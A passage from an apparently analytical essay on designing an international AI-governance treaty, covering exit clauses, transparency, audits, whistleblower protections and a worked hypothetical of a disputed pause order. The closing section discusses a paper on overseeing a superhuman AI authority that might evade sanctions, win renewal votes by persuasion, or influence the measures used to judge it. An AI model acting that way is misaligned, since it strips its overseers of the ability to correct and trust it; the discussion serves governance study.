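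The United States also announced its withdrawal from UNESCO in 1983 and returned in 2003, after the organisation cut its budget and changed its hiring. This is some evidence that a long absence can lead to reform, but the United States also returned to win support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of American membership of all intergovernmental organisations, according to IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*. In January 2026, he announced plans to leave 66 bodies, about half of them connected to the UN. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations of the kind von Borzyskowski and Vabulas study, and they point out that only a handful of these are on the list. Some of the 66, such as the UN University, have no state members.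 The list leaves out the UN itself and the World Bank, where the United States has a veto or the largest vote. Governments are least likely to leave organisations where they have other ways to stop decisions.

### How often states leave and return

Withdrawals are rarer than these cases suggest. In the largest study of exits, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news reports and archives for exits from 534 international organisations since 1914. They found 488, including cases in which an organisation suspended a member. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. The rate has not risen recently.

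States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when their power was declining, since a declining state can expect a worse bargain later. Nationalist and populist governments were not consistently more likely to withdraw. Organisations with tougher enforcement did not lose more members, which is encouraging for an AI agency, but few organisations in the sample could have stopped a member's most valuable industry.

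About 90 per cent of threats to leave did not end in withdrawal, and around half of the states that left later returned. These figures do not measure how often threats or exits succeeded. A government may drop a threat because it got its way, because it was bluffing or because voters replaced it. The researchers say that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform. *Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, found that institutional changes linked to exits and threats often made the organisations stronger. Threatening to leave is thus an unreliable way to weaken an agency, and the resulting changes may not be the ones the state wanted.

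Exits sometimes spread, though such clusters are unusual. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight other countries, including France and Portugal, had followed by 2017. In their 2024 study of 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that withdrawals in general did not make an organisation more likely to close. Exits by founding members raised the risk, whereas exits by economically powerful members were associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members reformed the organisation or became more united.

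The United States and China would be both founders and economic powers in the coalition draft, so these findings point in opposite directions for the members that matter most. The comparison is also limited in a more basic way, because a health agency can continue most of its work without one rich country, but a worldwide ban on large training runs could fail if one capable country left and resumed them.

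### The exit terms in the coalition draft

Scher and colleagues give every member a right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The wording comes from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but what follows is much stricter:

1. The state gives the technical body 12 months' notice.
2. During those months, it helps the agency certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves.
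3. Under supervision, it sends all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Executive Council approves, or makes them permanently unusable.
4. After leaving, it remains exposed to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

The third step would be very expensive, because a limit of only 16 H100 chips would cover ordinary commercial data centres as well as leading laboratories. A country with clusters equivalent to 100,000 H100s would surrender about $3 billion of hardware at 2025 prices, without compensation. It would also struggle to replace the chips, since members would normally refuse to export them to a non-member.

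The fourth step is less of a penalty than it looks, because the draft allows Protective Actions against any state, member or not. But a former member would lose the right to complain to the council that another state had misused Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues defend these terms because they fear that one country's exit could restart the AI race. With an ordinary notice period, rivals would only learn when to start racing. Taking away a departing country's chips first gives the remaining members less reason to attack it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the terms go beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. The draft also lets the council limit yearly chip production so that no country can build up a stockpile before leaving.

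The draft leaves out even stronger barriers that were considered. The United States and China could install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Governments could also move key data centres to third countries, which could seize them if a member withdrew. Any of these measures would make it almost impossible for a state to withdraw and keep using AI.

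Critics reply that no superpower would create an agency if it could never take back the power it gave. Scher and colleagues mainly answer that members may keep using chips under supervision, while outsiders would struggle to obtain any. This is a good reason for a country that imports its chips to join, but it is less persuasive for the United States, whose companies design most of these chips.

The critics are right about most members but overstate their case about the two on the council, the United States and China, which could agree to amend the treaty. Daßler and colleagues argue that vetoes and exit clauses are substitutes, since either can protect a state from harmful policies. Under the coalition draft, the United States and China have vetoes. A country such as Brazil has only the right to leave, and it would lose nearly all its AI infrastructure by doing so. In the terms of the earlier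 model, *c* is so large that the council could treat Brazil very badly before leaving became worthwhile.

The clause therefore preserves a legal right to leave the organisation, but not the practical freedom to leave that would make this right a check on the agency. A withdrawing government would escape inspections and the agency's control over research, but it would have no large clusters left to use. It would also lose bargaining power during the notice period. If the council offered better terms in the eleventh month, the state might already have destroyed its chips. Under a fairer procedure, inspectors would seal the clusters during the talks and remove them only on the last day. The sealed chips would earn nothing for a year, but the state could still change its mind, as Britain could.

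The withdrawal terms bind weak states tightly but rely on deterrence to restrain the United States and China, the two members most able to restart the race. If the United States gave notice, it would remain on the council for 12 months and could veto any proposed destination for its chips. It could then leave with the chips still in place, and China would have to either accept this or threaten force. The draft also has no rule for a council that loses one of its two members. Read literally, it would let China form a consensus alone and amend the treaty for everyone else.

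### Easier ways out

Miotti's compute-cap treaty has a more usable withdrawal right. A state can leave with six months' notice if it explains the extraordinary events behind its decision to the UN Secretary-General, and it keeps its hardware. Other governments would have a specific explanation to answer, which the coalition draft does not guarantee. But after leaving, a country with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times Miotti's upper limit, in about 12 days. The notice period would be the only real obstacle, and the state could use it to prepare data and staff.

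Finke recommends four months' notice for a different reason. Members might discover that an outsider was about to overtake them, and they would need time to respond. Finke chose the figure because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers examined. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

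Finke supports that advice partly by citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The example is a poor fit, because the treaty let members end it on two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for every member two years later. That outcome resembles the chain reaction that Scher and colleagues fear more than it supports having no exit clause.

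An AI treaty could let a state leave the agency but keep it bound by the treaty's limits, much as a state can leave the IAEA but remain under inspection. A government that no longer trusted the agency's head could withdraw its money and staff, while inspectors from a few other member states, chosen jointly, checked its data centres. It would lose some influence but keep its chips, so its threat to leave would be believable. The agency would lose money and authority, but no state would be freed from the limits on AI development.

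The treaty could also give weight to discontent among smaller members. For instance, if a quarter of them gave notice within a year, the treaty could require a conference with the power to change the council. The naval treaty had a simpler rule that any notice led to a conference within a year. When the powers met in London in December 1935, Japan demanded equality with the British and American fleets, and it walked out the next month. A conference might satisfy members who object to how the agency treats them, though it could not satisfy a state determined to rearm.

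## Publication duties, audit and confidentiality

A government cannot sensibly decide whether to leave an agency, or to challenge one of its orders, without knowing what the agency has done. A treaty can require four kinds of openness, which help to expose different abuses:

- *Publishing decisions with reasons* makes it harder for an agency to act beyond its mandate, because it must state which power it is using.
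- *Reporting to members* can expose selective enforcement, because governments can compare how the agency treated similar cases.
- *Opening documents on request* can reveal weak evidence or private lobbying, because outsiders choose what to ask for.
- *Financial and performance audit* gives an independent examiner access to the accounts and internal records. An auditor might find a hidden donation, or notice that an inspector had opened a company's training code without any reason.

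An agency writes its own reports and the reasons it gives for its decisions, so it can leave out whatever embarrasses it. It has less control over an auditor or a determined journalist, but both usually examine a decision months or years after it is made.

### Secrecy and leaks at the IAEA

The IAEA's statute forbids the Director-General and staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. Few governments would admit inspectors without such a rule. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's rule as a precedent and write that staff who leak face criminal penalties. But officials normally have immunity for their official acts, so the agency would usually have to waive it before they could be prosecuted.

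The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its reports on individual countries to member governments and publishes them only if its board agrees. When they leak, as those on Iran regularly do, the source is most likely a diplomat, whom the Director-General cannot discipline.

Secrecy can also leave an agency unable to defend itself. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency made a confidential arrangement with Iran for examining Parchin, a military site where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. American senators asked to see the text, and Yukiya Amano, then Director-General, refused. The Associated Press later published what it described as a draft, under which Iranians would take the samples themselves. Amano said such reports misrepresented the arrangement, but he could not publish the text to settle the argument.

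Leaks can help a state under inspection by revealing what inspectors suspect, so that it can prepare its answers and clean the buildings they may inspect. In 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Iranian officials had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare cover stories. The agency concluded in May 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents.

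Confidentiality rules can also harm inspectors. Internal OPCW documents leaked in 2019 showed that some staff doubted that the gas cylinders in the Douma chemical attack had fallen from the air. An OPCW inquiry found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and the organisation's head denied that they were whistleblowers. Russia used the documents to challenge the OPCW's findings. In 2023 another OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Even if the dissenting inspectors were wrong about the attack, they may have had a fair complaint about how the organisation handled their doubts. An agency that attached dissenting technical opinions to its reports would give its staff less reason to leak them.

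### The Pfizer messages

A 2001 EU regulation lets any citizen or resident request documents from the EU's institutions. An institution can refuse in order to protect, for example, public security, commercial interests or an investigation. The applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the European Ombudsman or the General Court.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, exchanged text messages with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, while the Commission was buying vaccines. A journalist, Alexander Fanta, first asked for the messages in May 2021, according to heise online's *Pfizergate*. Matina Stevi of the *New York Times* later asked for all their texts from January 2021 to May 2022. The Commission replied that it held no such documents, and Agence Europe's *European Commission failed to justify its refusal to grant access* dates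 that decision to November 2022.

The General Court annulled that decision on 14 May 2025. Judges normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it denies having a document, but an applicant can rebut this with relevant and consistent evidence. The newspaper had done so, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025). The Commission then had to give a credible explanation, but it had not said where it had searched, whether anyone had deleted the messages or why texts about buying vaccines would contain nothing important. Verfassungsblog's *Text Messages, Transparency, and the Rule of Law* (2025) criticises the court for passing up a rare chance to modernise its reading of the regulation.

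The newspaper won the case but did not get the messages. In July 2025 the Commission wrote that von der Leyen's head of cabinet had read them in 2021, decided that they only helped to arrange calls, and did not keep them. Von der Leyen's staff had since replaced her phone several times, and the old ones were "formatted and recycled" (Cook, 2025, *EU chief's texts to a pharma boss during pandemic were likely erased*). The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2181/2025/MIG* accepts that the messages probably no longer exist, but says that institutions should generally keep a requested document until any challenge is over. The Ombudsman doubted that a new inquiry could establish what had happened four years earlier, and instead opened one into a 2024 message from the French president, which the Commission also appears not to have kept.

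The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending, also asked the Commission for records of the early talks on its largest Pfizer contract, and reported in 2022 that it had received none.

The weak point was record-keeping. The Commission's rules require officials to register only "important information which is not short-lived", according to Access Info (2025), and the president's own office judged whether her messages qualified. An AI agency could archive its senior officials' messages automatically and let a records officer outside the Director-General's office decide what to delete. Otherwise, a duty to disclose documents might encourage officials to settle delicate matters by text.

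### Reporting without a penalty

The WTO's agreement on subsidies requires each member to report its subsidies, or to state that it has none. In practice the full reports are due every two years. ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) gives the number of missing reports in April 2026, from which the last column follows, since the WTO has 166 members:

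| Report due | Members that had not filed | Share that had filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 80 | 52% |
| 2023 | 78 | 53% |
| 2025 | 100 | 40% |

The share of members that failed to report rose from 25 per cent in 1995 to 48 per cent in 2017, according to WTO figures cited by Atieno. Reminders help a little. WTTL's *Turmoil at WTO over Subsidy Notifications and Environmental Policy Investigations* records an earlier count of 90 members without a 2023 report, and by April 2026 the number had fallen to 78.

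The Hinrich Foundation's *What happens when countries fail to notify new trade measures* notes that a government that does not report may face questions in a committee. These can create political pressure, but the committee is not a court. Another member can also report the undeclared subsidies itself, as the United States did in 2011 for about 200 Chinese programmes.

Almost five years after the 2021 deadline, nearly half the members had still not met their obligation to file, which they can ignore without penalty. These figures do not prove that governments are hiding subsidies. China, the EU and the United States had all filed for 2025, and many of the others may lack trained staff.

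An AI treaty could attach automatic consequences to its reporting duties. The coalition draft requires the technical body to approve every transfer of AI chips, so the treaty could block transfers to any state whose chip register was overdue. The block would have to be automatic, because otherwise the agency could punish one late state and excuse another. The agency could face automatic consequences too. For instance, a pause order might lapse after seven days unless the agency had published at least a short statement of its reasons.

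### What the coalition draft discloses

Scher and colleagues propose an agency that would tell the United States and China everything but owe other members very little information. The Director-General could tell other members more if doing so would reduce the risk of human extinction, a condition that would justify a warning about a dangerous laboratory more easily than an admission of error. The Director-General would have no clear authority, for example, to tell Brazil that the agency had delayed its training runs for no good reason. The agency could also publish only the evidence that supports a pause. The United States could probably use its veto to block a report about an American laboratory.

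The commentary acknowledges the tension between disclosure and secrecy but notes that the IAEA publishes detailed reports despite its duty of confidentiality. However, a board of 35 governments receives the IAEA's country reports and can vote to release them. Under the coalition draft, most members would have to trust two rivals to tell them if something went wrong.

The coalition draft does not provide for an external auditor. The two council members pay for the agency and adopt its budget, so no other government could insist on seeing the accounts. In the ISIA draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an assembly of all members oversees the budget. That draft allows voluntary contributions for safety research, and an auditor should examine these contributions because donors may expect favours. The coalition draft requires the agency to log its staff's access to training data, but not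 to show the logs to anyone independent.

Its rules on whistleblowers are much more detailed. Miotti had already proposed protections for them in 2023. Scher and colleagues would cancel non-disclosure agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against informants and their families, and have member states offer them asylum. The commentary points out that the IAEA's system does not protect informants from their own governments.

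The protections work less well for staff who report the agency itself. They cover anyone who gives credible information about a violation of the agreement or a serious risk of human extinction, so an inspector could qualify. But all the draft's examples, such as concealed chips and false declarations, describe misconduct by states or companies. Someone who exposed a leak of training code might have a claim, since the agreement requires the agency to protect secrets, but someone who exposed favouritism probably would not, because the draft contains no general duty to treat members equally. The ban on retaliation binds the member states but not the technical body, which could therefore dismiss an inspector for reporting. The technical body also runs the coalition's main reporting channel.

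The UN's treatment of Anders Kompass shows why staff who report abuse outside their agency need protection. In 2014 Kompass, a UN human rights official, gave the French authorities a confidential report on the sexual abuse of children by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him the next year for breaching confidentiality. It cleared him in 2016, and he then resigned. An AI treaty could let staff report to a reviewer outside the agency, and require the agency to prove that any later dismissal was unrelated to the report.

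The draft also has a conflict that could endanger informants. The technical body must protect their identities, but its duty to share everything with Washington and Beijing has no stated exception for them. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese cluster, the agency could forward the report to Beijing. The simplest correction would be to exempt informants' identities, and any details that reveal them, from the duty to share.

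### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

An AI agency would have a better reason for secrecy than most organisations, because its evidence could be dangerous. For example, it might pause a training run because the developer has found a way to train with a tenth of the normal computation. Publishing the method would let others copy it, and even confirming that it exists would show researchers that it was worth looking for. The drafts' ban on publishing prohibited research might also prevent the developer from defending itself in public.

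Scher and colleagues compare this with American nuclear law. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violated free speech. Secrecy rules can also be too broad. Until 1996 American export rules treated cryptography, which now protects online shopping, as a military technology.

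Much of what other governments need to know about an order would not help anyone build an AI system. The agency could publish the date, the country, the legal ground, the votes and whether a second team had reproduced the tests. It could put the method in a secret annex.

The annex could become public after a delay. This works well for commercial secrets, which lose value as products age, but less well for dangerous methods, which might stay dangerous for as long as the halt lasted. A treaty could require release after two years except for passages that an outside expert certified as still dangerous, so that the agency could not extend the secrecy by itself.

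Auditors and reviewers with security clearance could read the annex in the meantime. The main obstacle is a rule, common among intelligence services, that nobody may pass on a shared secret without the permission of the country that supplied it. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing such practices to protect sensitive information, and acknowledge that the rule may exclude even oversight bodies. Unless the treaty exempted auditors, a government that supplied doctored evidence could also prevent anyone from checking it.

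The agency could publish, for each country, the number of training runs it approved, refused and paused, and how long each decision took, without revealing any methods. Suppose it refuses 10 per cent of runs worldwide but six of the 20 that one country proposes. If every run had the same chance of refusal, a country proposing 20 runs would have six or more refused only about 1 per cent of the time. But if 50 countries each proposed 20 runs, there would be a 43 per cent chance that at least one of them had six or more refused. An auditor could therefore use the figures to decide which files to open, but not to prove bias. The figures would also omit runs that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

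## How the checks work together in one disputed order

Several safeguards would probably apply to a single order at once. Some would make others unnecessary, and some might fail for the same reason. The hypothetical case below shows how this could happen.

A laboratory in Brazil is training a model on 1,000 H100 chips. The training needs 6 × 10²³ operations, which is within the agency's limit of 10²⁴ and takes seven days at full speed. After three days, the United States gives the agency's Director-General test logs that seem to show a new training method needing only a tenth of the usual computation. If the logs are accurate, the finished model will be as capable as one trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That night the Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³, and the laboratory has to stop.

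The logs are wrong because American analysts confused the results of two different models. Inspectors can discover the error by repeating part of the training on the laboratory's machines, which takes a week. Meanwhile, the idle chips cost $48,000 a day at the price assumed earlier, $2 an hour each.

### Wrong evidence under the ISIA draft

The Director-General has a good reason to change the limit instead of pausing the run. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies allows a pause only when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, but allows an emergency change whenever there is a security risk. However, a new limit applies to every laboratory, so other governments whose runs have stopped may support Brazil, which would have to object alone to a pause.

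The dispute could then proceed as follows:

- **Day 0:** Brazil halts the run and complains to the board and the United States.
- **Day 1:** After 24 hours of seeking consensus, the board votes. The change needs a majority of those present and voting, so a tie defeats it. Nobody has tested the logs yet.
- **Day 2:** A majority of the board can approve a challenge inspection.
- **Day 3:** Inspectors enter the laboratory.
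- **Day 5:** The United States must explain itself to Brazil.
- **Day 10:** The inspectors find the mistake.
- **Day 11:** The board can vote again, this time with reliable evidence.
- **Day 30:** The change lapses unless the board has approved it.

Lawyers could disagree about whether a vote on day 1 or day 11 would free the laboratory. Emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests the board must wait. But the next clause requires the board to reject any change that fails to win a majority.

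*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes that the government requesting an inspection and the government being inspected both approve the inspectors. If Brazil requests an inspection of its own laboratory, it fills both roles, so other governments may doubt the result. The United States has little reason to request one while the order stands. Brazil's best hope is that a third government will request the inspection, perhaps one whose own laboratories have had to stop.

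Even after the order lapses, a run that a state has halted for exceeding the limit can resume only with the agency's approval, and the article sets no deadline for a decision. Brazil could report the job as a new run, which would count as approved if the agency did not respond for another 30 days. The laboratory might therefore be idle for 60 days and lose about $2.9 million, for which the emergency clause provides no compensation.

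Letting the run continue during the dispute would be dangerous. The draft presumes that any AI development aims at superintelligence if it breaks the limits and the agency has not explicitly authorised it. If the agency originally approved the Brazilian run by not replying to the report, that silence counts as approval but is hardly explicit authorisation. A lawful project could become a presumed attempt to build superintelligence overnight, and other states could consider Protective Actions against it.

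### Wrong evidence under the coalition draft

The coalition draft by Scher and colleagues gives both council members all the agency's information, which is one strong protection that the ISIA draft lacks. Chinese analysts would see the American logs almost immediately, and Chinese inspectors would already know the laboratory from approving the run. A rival intelligence service would probably be better than a board of diplomats at finding a mistake.

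If China vetoes the change, and the veto applies during the first 30 days, the order ends within hours. If China does nothing, the sequence is much worse for Brazil:

- **Day 0:** Brazil halts the run and complains to the United States and the council.
- **Day 5:** The United States gives its explanation.
- **Day 6:** Brazil asks the council for a ruling and an inspection. Both need consensus, so the United States can prevent a test of its own evidence. It can also refuse to let Brazil take part in the council's discussion.
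- **Day 30:** The change lapses unless both council members approve it.
- **Day 31 onwards:** The run needs the technical body's approval to resume, and the United States can veto that. If Brazil proposes a new run instead, American inspectors can withhold their written approval.

The laboratory could therefore stay closed after the order ended, without anyone proving an accusation. A year's closure would cost it about $17.5 million. China might intervene to embarrass Washington or build goodwill in Brazil, but it might prefer to save its influence for a dispute over a Chinese laboratory.

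### Wrong evidence before a court

The third agency is also invented. It has the same board and 30-day clause as the ISIA, but it must give written reasons for its order within a day. The laboratory can challenge the order in a court modelled on the EU's. The order stays in force during the case, and a special panel must rule within 14 days.

- **Day 1:** The laboratory receives the reasons and sues, whether or not the Brazilian government supports it.
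- **Day 3:** The judges read the American logs and appoint experts to repeat the training.
- **Day 10:** The experts find the mistake.
- **Day 15:** The court annuls the order.

By then, the laboratory has lost $720,000. Annulment treats an order as if it had never existed, so the run's original approval takes effect again. Annulment is better for the laboratory than expiry, which ends the order but leaves the laboratory needing permission. Compensation is less certain. In the EU, a claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and an honest mistake based on plausible logs might not qualify. To cover such a mistake, a compensation fund would have to pay even if nobody was at fault.

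If the court took as long as EU courts ordinarily do, it would rule more than a year after the order had lapsed. It could then declare the order unlawful and perhaps award damages, but the laboratory would have to rely on the board and the expiry date for release from the order.

### The same checks when the evidence is right

Now suppose that the logs are accurate and the laboratory really has found the new method. Four days of training remain, so anyone who can lift the order for four days can let the laboratory finish the model. The laboratory's staff would then know how to build it, even if a later order reversed the decision.

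The ISIA draft works fairly well here. Even if Brazil sits on the board and votes against the change, the board would uphold it about 99 per cent of the time if each of the other 14 members had the earlier 80 per cent chance of supporting a proper order. Six members could prevent a valid vote by staying away, but the order would still last until day 30. By then the inspectors would have repeated the training and confirmed the logs.

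Under the coalition draft, one friendly council member can defeat the order. China could veto it on day 0, and the laboratory would finish on day 4. The United States would have those four days to negotiate, impose sanctions or consider an attack. If all evidence is shared with both governments, American intelligence officers might not hand over logs that they know will reach Beijing, and the Director-General would then have no reason to act.

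In the agency with a court, the main danger is secret evidence. If the United States refused to show the judges where the logs came from, the agency would probably lose under the Kadi test, and the laboratory would finish on day 19. The court's experts could prevent this by running their own test, which would replace the secret evidence.

The table gives the outcomes, assuming that the Chinese veto applies during the first 30 days. It leaves out the Director-General, who could withdraw an order under any of the designs.

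| Design and evidence | Days until the order can be stopped | Actors able to stop it | Remedy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIA draft, wrong | 1 or 30, depending on how lawyers read the clause | 1: the board | No compensation in the emergency clause, and the run needs new approval |
| ISIA draft, right | 1 or 30 | 1: the board | A new order, if the run has not finished |
| Coalition draft, wrong | 0 with a veto, otherwise 30 | 2: the United States and China | No compensation in the emergency clause, and the accuser can keep refusing approval |
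| Coalition draft, right | 0 with a veto, otherwise 30 | 2: the United States and China | Sanctions or Protective Actions |
| Agency with a court, wrong | 1 or 30 through the board, 15 through the court | 2: the board and the court | Annulment, the original approval and perhaps compensation |
| Agency with a court, right | 1 or 30 through the board, 15 through the court | 2: the board and the court | A new order with better evidence, if the run has not finished |

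The number of actors who can stop an order is a poor guide to how well a design protects the laboratory. Under the coalition draft, two governments can do so, but one is the accuser and the other has no obligation to Brazil.

### Substitutes and shared weaknesses

Two checks can substitute for each other if either would undo the same mistake. An expiry date can free the laboratory from the order when the board is deadlocked, and a court can free it when a majority of the board is hostile. The United States and China can use a veto to do most of what a court would do, and faster. This may be why an agency designed around those two countries has no court, although every other member would need one.

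Withdrawal cannot replace any of these checks in an urgent case, because Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the coalition draft both impose a 12-month notice period and a loss of chips.

Other checks work only in combination. For example, the expiry date forces the board to vote, but the vote does not protect anyone if the members cannot see the evidence. Similarly, publishing the reasons would help little if nobody had the power to act on them.

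Adding more checks also achieves little if the same people control all of them. Suppose the coalition draft gained an independent reviewer. The United States and China would still control the agency's head, its rulings and its budget. If they also chose and paid the reviewer, an order that suited both governments would meet no resistance.

Three checks give less protection when the same governments can make them all fail. Suppose the council, the reviewer and a budget committee each fail to stop 30 per cent of improper orders. If they fail independently, only 2.7 per cent of improper orders get past all three. Now suppose that the two governments both want the improper order in 20 per cent of cases, that all three checks fail in those cases, and that each check independently misses 12.5 per cent of the rest. Each check still misses 30 per cent overall, so examining them one at a time would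 not reveal the problem, but about 20 per cent of improper orders now get past all three. A fourth check under the same governments would barely change that figure, whereas an independent one that also misses 30 per cent would reduce it to 6 per cent.

The ISIA draft spreads control more widely through its assembly. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has every member contribute to the budget, on a scale derived from the UN's. The United States and China together pay about 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so they could still cripple the agency by withholding money unless the board set a lower ceiling on contributions.

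Even when control is divided, the checks can fail if they all rely on the same evidence. If 15 governments vote on the basis of the same inaccurate logs, they may all make the same mistake in good faith. A reviewer and a court that read only those logs could repeat it. In the invented case, the most useful safeguard is the test on the laboratory's own machines, because it does not depend on the accuser. The test would also confirm accurate logs, which protects against wrongly dismissing them. Drafters could therefore require the agency to begin such a test on the day it issues an emergency order, without waiting for a vote or a request.

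### When the agency understands more than its overseers

The checks might also all depend on the same ability to understand what the agency is doing. Rost (2026) examines this problem in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* by imagining an AI system far more capable than any human institution. Governments give the system a limited job, such as verifying compliance with a treaty. Humans can override it and must periodically renew its authority, and Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

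The argument starts from central banks. If a bank explains its decisions poorly, legislators can still question its leaders and governments can still replace them. Weakness in one check does not automatically weaken the others, because the overseers know enough economics to judge the results for themselves. With the imagined AI system, these checks fail together because the overseers cannot follow its reasons, assess its answers to their questions, or tell when it deserves a sanction. The system might also evade any sanction they impose.

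Both MIRI drafts would create agencies with human staff, so the full argument does not apply to them. But board members would often know less than the inspectors, and the gap could widen if the agency used advanced AI to analyse training runs. Suppose an AI system, instead of American analysts, had accused the Brazilian laboratory for reasons no human could follow. The board, the reviewer and the judges might all have to accept or reject the accusation without being able to check the reasoning.

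Rost anticipates the objection that a framework built on democratic theory will inevitably condemn an AI ruler, and replies that the same framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. This answers the charge of circularity reasonably well, but it does not establish that human institutions have independent checks. The paper mostly examines one requirement per institution, such as legitimacy in software used for criminal sentencing and accountability in central banks, so it cannot show how all the requirements behave within a single institution. It also describes how weaknesses in financial regulation reinforced one another in the crisis of 2007 and 2008, when nobody had superhuman abilities. Checks can therefore fail together whenever they depend on the same thing, and a gap in ability is only one way this can happen.

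The best reply to Rost is that some checks do not require overseers to understand the agency's reasoning. The 30-day limit would end the order against the laboratory even if nobody on the board could understand the evidence. Overseers could also test the accusation without following the argument for it, by training two small models, one with the laboratory's method and one without it, and comparing them. Rost accepts part of this reply, suggesting that such a system should operate only where people can judge outcomes and that several AI systems should check one another. These cross-checks would help less if the systems had similar training and made the same mistakes.

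The reply is strongest for claims that a test can settle within days and much weaker for predictions, such as a warning that a harmless-looking method will become dangerous when someone combines it with next year's chips. An expiry date also gives little protection if a very persuasive system can win the renewal vote every month. Rost adds that the system might influence the measures people use to judge it, so even a good record could mislead them.

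A treaty could let an AI system's warning justify an initial 30-day order to stop a laboratory, but allow renewal only if human inspectors had reproduced the evidence. The drawback is that an order based on a correct warning would also expire if no human could test the warning.
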